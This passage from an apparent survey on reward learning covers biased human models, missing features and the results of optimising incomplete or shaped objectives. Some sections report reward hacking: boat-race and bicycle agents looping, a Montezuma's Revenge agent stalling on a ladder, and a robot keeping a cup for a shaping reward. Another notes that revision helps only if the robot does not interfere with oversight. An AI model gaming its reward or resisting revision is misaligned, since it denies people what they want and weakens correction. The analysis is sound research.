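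The positive result excludes such quirks by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere as the parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. The expected error is then bounded linearly:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ\* is the true objective, θ̃ is the inferred one, and D is the KL divergence at the true objective, averaged over the states the person visits. With unlimited data, the robot picks the objective under which its model best predicts the person. No model can predict the person better than the person's own probabilities do, so moving from θ\* to θ̃ improves the average log probability by at most D. Under the curvature condition, the gain can be this small only if θ̃ is close to θ\*.

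The bound can still be loose. In the coffee example, with β equal to 1 and the laptop penalty as the only unknown, 2/c is about 19 if the penalty lies between 0 and 3, and about 16,000 if it can be as high as 10. People with penalties of 9 and 10 both take the long route almost every time, so a tiny error in the predicted frequency can greatly change the estimated penalty. The condition can also fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

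They also bound D for two common biases. If the person misjudges how likely each outcome is, D grows at most in proportion to the misjudgement. If the person is short-sighted, D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. The multiplier for misjudged outcomes includes 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 at the discount factor of 0.98 used in their grid experiments, so this guarantee is also weak for tasks where distant rewards matter.

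The experiments were more encouraging than these constants suggest. In the grids, a simulated person chose between a nearby reward and a larger one beyond lava while underestimating the chance of slipping or undervaluing the future. In the game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged their thrusters or were still learning to fly, and the robot had to infer where they were trying to land. In every case, when the robot's model of the person was only slightly wrong, so was the objective it inferred.

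In the test with human data, ten people flew the lander, and Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate their pooled flights. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred landing site shrank steadily as the researchers blended the robot's model from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. But blending moves the model straight towards the right answer, so researchers who correct one bias but not another may not see such steady progress. The test also measured error as the distance between objectives, and a small distance can still cause a large loss if the robot moves to an environment that magnifies the difference.

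### When irrational behaviour is informative

A person's biases do not always make their objective harder to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, including optimists, people who overestimate their control over chance events, and people who plan only a few steps ahead. They compared how much a robot that knew the bias could learn from each kind of person. In small random tasks, every bias except one based on loss aversion could make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, given the right strength and enough data.

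A driver's short-sightedness can help a robot infer the driver's preferences. Consider four simulated drivers who differ only in how much they care about speed and who want to merge into a lane with two slower cars. If they plan seven steps ahead, they all merge between the two cars, so a robot can learn almost nothing about which driver it is watching. If they plan only three steps ahead, those who care a lot about speed leave the road to overtake the front car, while the others merge. A robot that knows how far ahead the driver plans can use this difference to gain about half of the information needed to identify the driver.

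If the robot does not know about the bias, the same behaviour misleads it. Chan and colleagues place a small reward near a person and a larger one further away. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the small reward because they never consider the large one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one. Across the random tasks, this assumption could leave the robot with a worse estimate than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

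The robot could avoid this with an inexact model of the person. A robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a robot that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount factor. All the people were simulated, because the researchers had no independent way to learn a real person's reward function and check the robot's answer against it.

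### How much noise to assume

Even a robot that uses the noisily rational model has to choose β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If the person never errs, the true objective remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability the robot assigns to that mistake under the true objective shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. Suppose someone minds the laptop but absent-mindedly takes the short route once. The robot's belief that they mind drops from 0.5 to 0.38 if it assumes β = 0.3, to 0.14 if β = 1, and to 0.003 if β = 3.

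The earlier result that a wrong β leaves the ranking of options intact applies to a robot that has seen enough to estimate how often the person makes each choice. With only a few observations, β determines how much each one changes the robot's belief, and a robot that sets β too high can act on a single mistake by the person.

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by giving people a known objective and recording how well they pursue it. In their simulations, five responses for each of four known objectives were enough for the robot to do about as well as if it knew the true β. The fitted value also helped when simulated people had systematic biases that the formula does not describe, and when real people gave the feedback. This conflicts less with Chan and colleagues' results than it seems to, because their robot used a fixed β of 10 in the random tasks. Biased choices count as noise in the formula,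 so fitting β to a biased person lowers it and makes the robot more cautious. That limits the damage from the bias, but the robot has to model the bias to learn from it, as it did with the short-sighted drivers.

### Learning the model of the person

Recent work tries to estimate people's biases, including false beliefs, from their behaviour instead of assuming them. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people who compare short stretches of robot behaviour. In one example, two people want the robot to reach the same goal, but only one knows it can move through walls. Each scores a stretch by the reward it collects plus what they expect to follow. The person who doesn't know will therefore give a low score to a stretch that ends just behind a wall, right next to the goal. A robot that attributes the low score to the reward will misunderstand the goal. If it models what people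 want separately from what they expect, it can recover a reward function that matches their preferences despite the false belief.

Other biases come from limited attention. To tell a person who doesn't mind the laptop from one who never notices it, a robot would need a theory of what people notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) provides a theory of this kind. In its model, a driver plans using a simplified picture of the road with only some of the objects on it. Keeping each object in mind takes effort, so drivers tend to include those that matter to the plan. Habits also affect what they include. For example, a driver who learned somewhere warm may overlook ice.

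Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice, then tried to explain the driver's behaviour with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The method could not reproduce the behaviour, even when they let it add a reward for driving on ice and fit the noise and discount factor. The original driver crossed each of two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The attention model recovered the habits of simulated drivers in traffic scenes from real roads, using about 12 minutes of driving for each driver. It was less accurate for habits involving dangerous objects. In a simpler driving task, the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers attended to parked cars whatever their habits were.

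These tests gave the method the driver's true reward, so they show that a robot can infer what someone overlooks if it already knows what they want. A robot that serves people usually has to infer both. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) try to infer both what people want and how far ahead they look, using data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. Their system trains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, then learns which planner best matches people in each situation. It correctly predicted 65% of pedestrians' actions and 72% of drivers' actions, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

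The inferred objective changed much less. The rewards from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues first learn the reward while giving every planner equal weight, and only then fit how far people look ahead in each situation. The second step can improve the predictions but cannot change the reward. Better predictions are also weak evidence of a better objective, since a program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted them even more accurately, at 69% and 79%.

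## Preferences about things the robot does not represent

A robot with an accurate model of how people choose can still go wrong if its features leave out what the person cares about. Suppose a pale carpet lies under both routes to the desk. The person doesn't want coffee on it, so they carry the cup through the hall, a route of length 4 that also avoids the laptop. The robot has features for length and for passing the laptop but none for the carpet. With β = 1, it gives a trip through the hall a probability of 0.11 if the person minds the laptop and 0.04 if they don't. Both numbers are low because the hall route is needlessly long under either objective. But Bayes' rule depends only on their ratio, so one trip raises the robot's belief that the person minds the laptop from 0.5 to 0.75, and three trips raise it to 0.97.

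Keeping a probability for each possible objective, instead of a single best guess, does not prevent this. The probabilities have to sum to one, so evidence can shift probability from one objective to another but can't lower it for all of them at once. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a robot reasons about which hypothesis is correct but never about whether any of them is.

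Before the robot rescales the probabilities, they show that both objectives predict the person's trips poorly. Even the better objective gives three hall trips in a row a probability of about 1 in 800, whereas someone picking among the three routes at random would make them 1 time in 27. The robot can use this information if it treats β as unknown. Suppose it starts by giving β = 1 and β = 0 equal probability under each objective. After three trips, the probability of β = 0 is 0.98, and the belief that the person minds the laptop is only 0.51. Although the person was not choosing at random, a low β here means that no objective the robot can consider explains what they did, so the robot learns almost nothing about the laptop from trips that had nothing to do with it.

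### A push away from the body

Bobu and colleagues developed this idea for robot arms that people correct by hand. An arm carrying a cup passes too close to someone, who pushes it away from their body. The robot's only feature is distance to the table. The push goes mostly sideways but also brings the arm a little lower, and the lower position is the only change that the robot's model can register. The usual learning rule, which assumes that every push concerns a feature the robot has, is

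θ′ = θ − α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Here ξ_R is the planned motion, ξ_H is the same motion bent in the direction of the push, Φ adds up each feature along a motion, and α is the step size. The weights in this version are costs, so a push that reduces the distance to the table raises the cost of being far from it. The robot infers that the person wants the cup lower and moves the rest of its path towards the table. It has learned nothing about keeping clear of the person, who now has to correct the cup's height as well.

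The remedy checks whether the person's effort fits what the robot thinks they wanted. If the robot thinks they wanted the cup lower, a mostly sideways push is a poor fit, because someone who wanted that would have pushed down. The method has five steps.

1. The robot works out what the push does to its features, which here is a small drop in the distance to the table.
2. It finds u\*, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on those features.
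3. It compares the effort of u\* with that of the real push u, and estimates β as k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions of a push.
4. It converts this estimate into a probability that the push concerned one of its features, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
5. It multiplies the usual change in the weights by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with that probability.

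In two dimensions, a push of 4 units sideways and 3 down has a squared effort of 25. Pushing straight down by 3 would have lowered the arm just as much with a squared effort of 9, so the estimate of β is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. A push of 1 unit sideways and 3 down has a squared effort of 10, which gives an estimate of 1. A robot using the usual rule would learn the same thing from both pushes.

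The five steps are a quick test of whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about. If it clearly wasn't, the robot leaves its weights almost unchanged. Updating a joint belief over β and all the weights, as in the carpet example, would be more thorough, but it takes too long to do while someone is holding the arm.

### Evidence from pushes and demonstrations

To calibrate the fourth step, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup, by pushing it once in each run. The participants tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their own body or its tilt, and the arm did not learn from the pushes. The researchers then calculated what β would have been if the robot had represented different subsets of these features. The estimates were significantly higher when the subset included the feature the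 person meant to change. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the others appreciably, so a robot using the usual rule would have learned something false from them.

Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers chose the desired motion and showed it to the participants, who tried both learning rules. The cautious rule kept the arm significantly closer to the desired motion, as measured by its features, when the relevant feature was missing, and the two rules did about equally well when it was present.

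Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the cautious rule, but they didn't rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding what they wanted. One would expect this, because the rule keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what people want.

The follow-up paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), reports the same push experiments and adds full demonstrations. Because no one was waiting for the robot to respond to a demonstration, it had time to compute the joint belief over weights and β, comparing 19 sets of weights at nine levels of β. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance from the laptop.

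When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence that the laptop was the reason. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for, its confidence in every objective was low. After the researchers changed the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from these that the laptop mattered. A missing feature can go undetected when a feature the robot does have happens to vary with it.

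The fourth case produced the opposite error. People who were keeping the cup close to the table lowered it gradually. The robot's table feature adds up the distance at every moment, so the motion that scores best drops to the table at once and then moves along just above it. A single natural demonstration looked too noisy to identify the objective, even though the robot had the right feature, but all 12 demonstrations together were enough.

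Richer hypothesis spaces make a missing feature harder to detect, because some objective in them will usually fit a single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem that only more data, and more varied data, can reduce. Their method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. Ghosal and colleagues used a fitted β to measure how error-prone a person is, while Bobu and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that the robot lacks a feature. A clumsy push and a push about a feature the robot lacks can produce the same β. The robot can reasonably learn less from either push, but asking the person to teach a new feature would help only with the second.

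### Teaching the robot a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot can learn a missing feature from a person. When β is below a threshold, the robot asks for examples of the feature. The person places the arm where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The researchers call this movement a feature trace.

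A trace contains a lot of information because the feature should be stronger at each point than at every later one. In experiments on a real arm, traces averaged 39 recorded states, and a trace of that length supplies 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns a score between 0 and 1 that fits these comparisons, with all traces starting at about the same score and ending at about the same lower score. The robot adds this score to its features with an initial weight of zero, then sets the weight using the earlier push that it could not explain.

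An expert tested the method against a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. With ten traces, the method learned rewards closer to the true ones across the arm's reach than the network did with ten demonstrations. Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator, where 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged an arm with a cursor and gave ten traces for each of three features. The features learned from their traces were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on these features were still more accurate than those the network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

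However, the researchers told these participants which feature to teach. Someone who has pushed a robot away has to work out what bothered them, and Bobu and colleagues note that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to show by moving the robot's arm.

New features are also limited to what the robot records. Ngui and colleagues tried to teach several networks that a robot should avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but need not when the cup is closed. They gave each network traces with an open cup and traces showing that nothing mattered when the cup was closed. The original feature-trace method learned the same feature for both cups because its input did not include whether a cup was open. Two networks that received this information came close to zero error for the closed cup. Someone had to decide in advance that the robot should record whether cups are open, so adding features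 expands the hypothesis space but still leaves it limited.

### Letting a language model propose the feature

A language model can suggest a missing feature without any traces. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives a language model both a person's demonstration and the motion the robot would have chosen. The model identifies the feature that best explains the difference and writes code to measure it. The robot then refits its weights, and the cycle repeats until its motion is close enough to the demonstration.

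Peng and colleagues scored the results from 0 for the worst possible motion to 1 for the best. A simulated arm that had learned to avoid a laptop scored 0.93 when the laptop moved. When a person moved, it scored only 0.53 for distance from the person, the feature missing in the push example. A language model that wrote the entire reward without comparing the two motions did just as well. The researchers also used the true features to decide when the robot had learned enough, which a robot in someone's home couldn't do.

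This system can only add features, so over time a robot may accumulate ones that are irrelevant or too narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to add, generalise or remove features in response to spoken-style corrections. If a person tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, FLEX can add a feature for the laptop, generalise it to all electronics and remove an irrelevant feature for a wooden bowl. Demonstrations then set the weights. The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives on small grids, using the same scale from 0 to 1.

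| Edits needed | FLEX | Peng and colleagues (add only) | Remove only | One prompt for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

On a simulated arm, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it through a series of five corrections, while the alternatives got worse as they collected spurious features. Twelve people then typed corrections for three of the systems. They rated FLEX above the add-only system for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences, but did not rate it significantly easier to use. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the competing systems moved it erratically.

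The language model was GPT-4o, released in 2024. In 105 separate trials of each operation, it made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when removing. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six contains at least one error. The near-perfect scores on the grids suggest that many of these errors do little harm, and newer models may make fewer.

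A better language model may not help with unusual preferences. FLEX relies on common sense about what people want, which its developers say fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. Someone who worries about an old laptop but not about their waterproof phone could get a robot that avoids both. The user study did not test this, because the researchers assigned every participant a preference that common sense would supply, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX also ignores wording in a correction that indicates how strong a preference is, so a request to stay "even further away" from the laptop does not change the laptop's weight. A robot may also have the right feature but have learned too little about it, a problem that *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses.

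### When the person and the robot expect different results

Even when every relevant feature is available, a person can write a reward that produces the wrong behaviour. People choose a reward by imagining what the robot will do with it, and they may be mistaken about the robot or its surroundings. Suppose someone believes that the long route to the desk has length 2, and sets the penalty for passing the laptop at 2. They calculate that the short route scores −3 and the long route −2, so they expect the robot to take the long route. If the long route actually has length 5, it scores −5, and the robot will take the short route past the laptop. With a penalty of 10, the robot would have taken the long route in either case.

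Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) prove in *Expectation Alignment* that sometimes no reward works in both the person's model of the task and the robot's. They describe what a person wants as a set of expectations, each of which limits how often the robot should be in certain states. For example, the person might expect the robot never to enter one room and to reach the desk at some point. A reward is good enough for the person if every plan they think the robot might choose under it meets their expectations in their own model. It is misspecified for the robot if some plan that is optimal in the robot's model breaks one of those expectations. The theorem is that, for some pairs of models and sets of expectations, every reward that is good enough for the person is misspecified for the robot.

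The proof uses two switches. The left one leads to an unsafe end state and the right one to a safe end state, but the person believes the reverse. A reward that favours the left switch therefore looks right to the person but sends the robot to the unsafe state, while a reward that favours the right switch would work but looks wrong to them. The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. If the person could reward the safe state itself, the same reward would suit both the person's model and the correct one, since the best choice under each model would be the switch that leads to the safe state in that model.

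The conflict can also arise when the reward attaches to states. Suppose a robot should tidy both the kitchen and the study, and its reward for each minute depends only on which room it is in. The person thinks the robot has to go through the kitchen to reach the study, so they must reward a minute in the study more than a minute in the kitchen to make it move on. In fact the robot reaches the study first, so this reward keeps it there and the kitchen stays untidy. Rewarding the kitchen more would work in the real house, but in the person's model the robot would then stay in the kitchen.

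In a case like this, it wouldn't help the robot to infer exactly which reward the person has in mind. The expectation that it will tidy both rooms still makes sense in either model, so Mechergui and Sreedharan make expectations the objective. The robot should find a plan π such that, for every expectation e,

x_π(S_e) satisfies the limit that e sets

where S_e is the set of states that the expectation concerns and x_π(S_e) is how often the plan visits them, with later visits counting for less. The robot calculates this in its own model, which the theory treats as accurate. If no such plan exists, the robot should recognise that.

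The robot has to infer the person's expectations from the reward they wrote, because the person hasn't listed them. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm handles the case where some states are forbidden and others are required. It finds the best plans for that reward in the person's model. A state that none of these plans visits might be forbidden, and a state that all of them visit might be required. The robot then looks for a plan in its own model that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one. If it can't find such a plan, it asks about particular states that rule it out, then tries again. In one test, the robot could use a moving walkway that the person did not know about. The person could not have considered the walkway when writing the reward, so high reward alone is no reason to use it.

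The tests used simulated grids of up to 144 squares, and a program answered the robot's questions correctly. The robot asked an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, depending on the task, and its plans broke no expectations. The comparison was a simplified form of inverse reward design, a 2017 method that treats a written reward as evidence of the one the person meant. This simplified version asked no questions and broke an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations, depending on the task. The new algorithm's guarantee holds only if the robot starts with a correct account of what the person believes about the task, including their mistakes. A robot in a real home would also have to infer those beliefs.

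## What happens when a robot optimises an incomplete objective

A robot whose objective has no feature for the carpet may still never spill coffee on it. The omission does harm only if the robot can do better on its objective by neglecting the carpet, and searches hard enough to find out how. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) ask what happens when that search has no limit.

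### The attributes left out

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number measures an attribute that the person cares about, such as how fast the coffee comes or how clean the carpet is. The true objective is a utility function U(s) that rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if its cost C(s), which also rises with every attribute, is at most 0. Attribute i cannot fall below its lower bound bᵢ. The modelled objective includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only assumption about the robot's route through the feasible states is that its modelled objective ends up as high as those states allow.

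Suppose the robot settles in a state where the carpet, which its objective omits, is cleaner than its lower bound. The robot could let the carpet get slightly dirtier and use the freed resources to bring coffee faster. This new state is feasible and scores higher on the modelled objective, so the robot can't have settled in the old one. It can settle only where every omitted attribute is at its lower bound.

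The proof applies only to attributes that compete. Keeping the carpet clean may take longer because it requires a detour. Keeping the mug the same colour takes no extra time or effort, so a robot that ignores the colour has no reason to change it.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through an example with two attributes. For the coffee robot, x could be speed and y the cleanliness of the carpet. Utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if

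2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of an attribute takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best feasible state divides the resources equally, with x and y both at about 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. A robot that maximises only x lets y fall to 0. That leaves 2ˣ ≤ 19, so x and utility both end at about 4.25.

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
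| Highest utility on the way | 6.58 | 6 |
| Utility at the end | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The middle row assumes that the robot lowers y only after using up all the spare resources. Starting from (3, 3), the robot leaves the person worse off, and starting from (2, 2), slightly better off. In both cases the person would have been better off if the robot had stopped earlier.

### How bad the result can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the final utility can be arbitrarily low. Neth calls this condition Compactness. It requires that, for every number u, the set of states that are possible (C(s) ≤ 0) and have utility of at least u (U(s) ≥ u) is compact. A compact set includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility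 below u. The definition of the set does not include the lower bounds.

The theorem concerns continuous modelled objectives that omit at least one attribute and rise with the rest. Compactness holds if and only if, for every such objective, every omitted attribute k and every utility level u, utility ends at or below u as the modelled objective approaches its highest feasible value if the lower bound b_k is low enough and the other lower bounds stay fixed.

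Compactness leads to this result because the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, so one of them scores highest on the modelled objective. If attribute k can fall further, the robot can exceed that score by trading a little of k for an attribute in its objective. It must therefore end up in a state outside the set, with utility below u. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −100 instead of 0, the robot would finish with x at 4.32 and utility at about −96.

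Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to show that a robot does harm. His example satisfies Compactness, yet the robot that starts at (2, 2) helps, because y cannot fall below 0. If y could fall to −0.3, the robot would cause a loss instead of a gain, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that y can fall that far.

He also objects that Compactness is too strong, since it excludes every utility function that has a floor. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get for someone. Suppose the person's utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks all states exactly as x + y does but stays between 0 and 1. The robot behaves as before, and from (3, 3) it still leaves the person worse off. But every state now has a utility of at least 0, so the set for u = 0 contains every state with an acceptable cost. That set extends downwards without end, so Compactness fails.

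Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps some unmentioned attribute above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state that puts it at its lower bound is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, a robot that reaches a stable state misses the best one, because it drives all the unmentioned attributes to their lower bounds. Under Actual Balance, it also ends with lower utility than it started with. The start at (3, 3) meets both conditions. The start at (2, 2) meets only Minimal Balance, because its utility is 4 and the best state with y at 0 has utility 4.25. Both conditions still hold when utility is changed to lie between 0 and 1, because they depend only on how the person ranks states.

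Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but a designer can use it as a test by asking whether the person would rather keep things as they are than accept any result in which the carpet is as dirty as it can get. For a robot that brings coffee, the answer is probably yes. Neth also suggests comparing the utility lost through an incomplete objective with the utility given up to find the complete one. In the example, the robot ends 2.4 below the best feasible state, so measuring and maximising the whole utility function would be worth a loss of up to 2.4.

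These results describe the state the robot eventually reaches, but not how soon the harm comes. A robot that stops after one delivery may never reach that state.

### Objectives that are almost right

Adding the missing attributes does not remove the danger, because the robot can still weigh them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent whose value function has passed a test of how closely it matches the human one, and ask what such a test can miss. They call a value function catastrophic if, as the optimiser's power grows without limit, maximising it drives the expected human value down to the value of the worst state, for every starting distribution and every method of optimisation.

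In the simplest version, people and the agent each score a finite number of states from 0 to 1, and the test allows them to disagree on a small fraction of those states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic scoring function can pass even when the test allows only one wrong state. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent sets two switches.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
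|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about only one of the four states, but it will choose that one. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, so a test would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million. The requirement is looser if people regard some states as perfect, because a catastrophic function must then be wrong about all of those states as well.

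When the states form a continuum, no test of this kind is strict enough. Cross and colleagues add a spike to the human value function at the worst state. The spike is so thin that a test drawing states at random will almost never sample it, but a powerful optimiser will find it because it searches for the highest score.

Their third version follows Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, except that the agent's objective rises with every attribute the person cares about. The objective can still trade the attributes off at the wrong rate. If the feasible states are bounded, optimising some objective of this kind lowers human value to η or below if and only if there is a feasible state with value η or less where no attribute can rise without another falling. A restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction could therefore serve as many meals as possible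 and satisfy nobody.

The loss depends heavily on how wrong the robot's trade-off between attributes is. In Neth's example, a robot that maximises x + 0.05y lets y fall to 0, even though its objective includes both attributes. A robot that maximises x + 0.5y underrates y by half, yet it ends with a utility of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best.

Cross and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. They prove that catastrophic functions exist, but not how often training would produce one. They describe the spiked function as not particularly natural and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to match human values well. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the functions that training can produce. An obvious candidate is one that gives simpler functions higher probability, but a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used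 to describe it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem by asking how much a designer would have to tell the agent. They consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises an objective fixed in advance. For it to reach a safety threshold v, the information that its modelled objective contains about the true one must be at least

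(1/p) · D(v ‖ q)

Here q measures how well the agent would do with an arbitrary objective. D(v ‖ q) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and q, and it grows as q approaches 0. The number p is small when the agent is unlikely to be able to reach any given outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify many of them.

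The size of this bound depends on its inputs. With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p at one in a million, it comes to 2.3 million bits, less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount for a coding agent by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. But a person who dislikes coffee on the carpet dislikes it in every room and on every day, and a robot with the right feature can learn this as a single weight.

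### Rewarding the means as well as the end

An objective can also go wrong by including something the person wants only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and chose them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

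This seemingly minor mistake leads to the worst possible result in a three-state task they construct. A coffee robot could face the same task. It earns 0 while waiting for an order, −1 for each step carrying a cup and 100 for handing the cup over. It then waits for the next order, which comes with a probability of 0.01 at each step. A robot that fills every order averages about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the designer sets the reward for carrying a cup at 5 per step to encourage progress. Under this modelled objective, filling orders averages about 1.03 per step, while picking up one cup and never handing it over averages 5. The robot therefore keeps the cup, and the person gets −1 per step, the lowest average the task allows. Any carrying reward above about 0.99 would have the same effect, even though the handover is worth a hundred times as much.

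Potential shaping also rewards progress but avoids this trap, because the robot earns nothing extra by staying where it is.

Marklund and colleagues consider a modelled objective that mixes the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the reward a person can expect to follow from that state. They prove that in their three-state task, any share of value in the mixture, however small, makes the robot do as badly as possible if the final reward is large enough and the wait afterwards is long enough.

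A robot can learn this mixture from people even if no designer adds it. Researchers who learn rewards from comparisons of short clips often assume that people judge each clip only by the reward within it, but people also consider what they expect to happen next, as with the stretch that ended just behind a wall. If people do this when comparing single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

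Agents have failed in similar ways in cases the proof doesn't cover. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a reward learned from people climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. In a boat race, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same ones. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, circled the goal and never reached it.

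In all these tasks, the robot cannot return to the real goal often, and it can stay indefinitely at a stage that only leads to that goal. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state task, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. Designers can also fix a loop once they have seen it, but each fix deals with only one stage, and the robot may then get stuck at another.

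### Letting the person revise the objective

The results on missing attributes assume that the robot keeps one objective permanently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then give the robot a new objective or switch it off. Another remedy relies more on the robot, which treats the stated reward as evidence of what the person meant.

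Revision alone guarantees nothing. A robot might destroy a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, before the person has a chance to react. Against the worst such robot, the person can do no better than switch it off at once and gain nothing. To prove that revision helps, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need to know which attributes matter most at the moment. They measure this by the sensitivity of attribute i, the utility it adds per unit of cost:

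(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Suppose the modelled objective can mention at most J attributes. At each interval, the person picks the J most sensitive ones and gives the robot the true utility function with all the other attributes frozen at their current values. Under these conditions, utility rises between one revision and the next:

- Compactness holds, U is concave and C is convex, and both are smooth. Loosely, returns diminish and costs do not.
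- The J attributes are strictly more sensitive than all the others.
- The robot is efficient, so it gives up an unmentioned attribute only as far as it needs to in order to raise the mentioned ones.
- The robot changes the world slowly enough that the ranking of sensitivities still holds at the next revision.
- The robot does not interfere with the person's ability to revise the objective.

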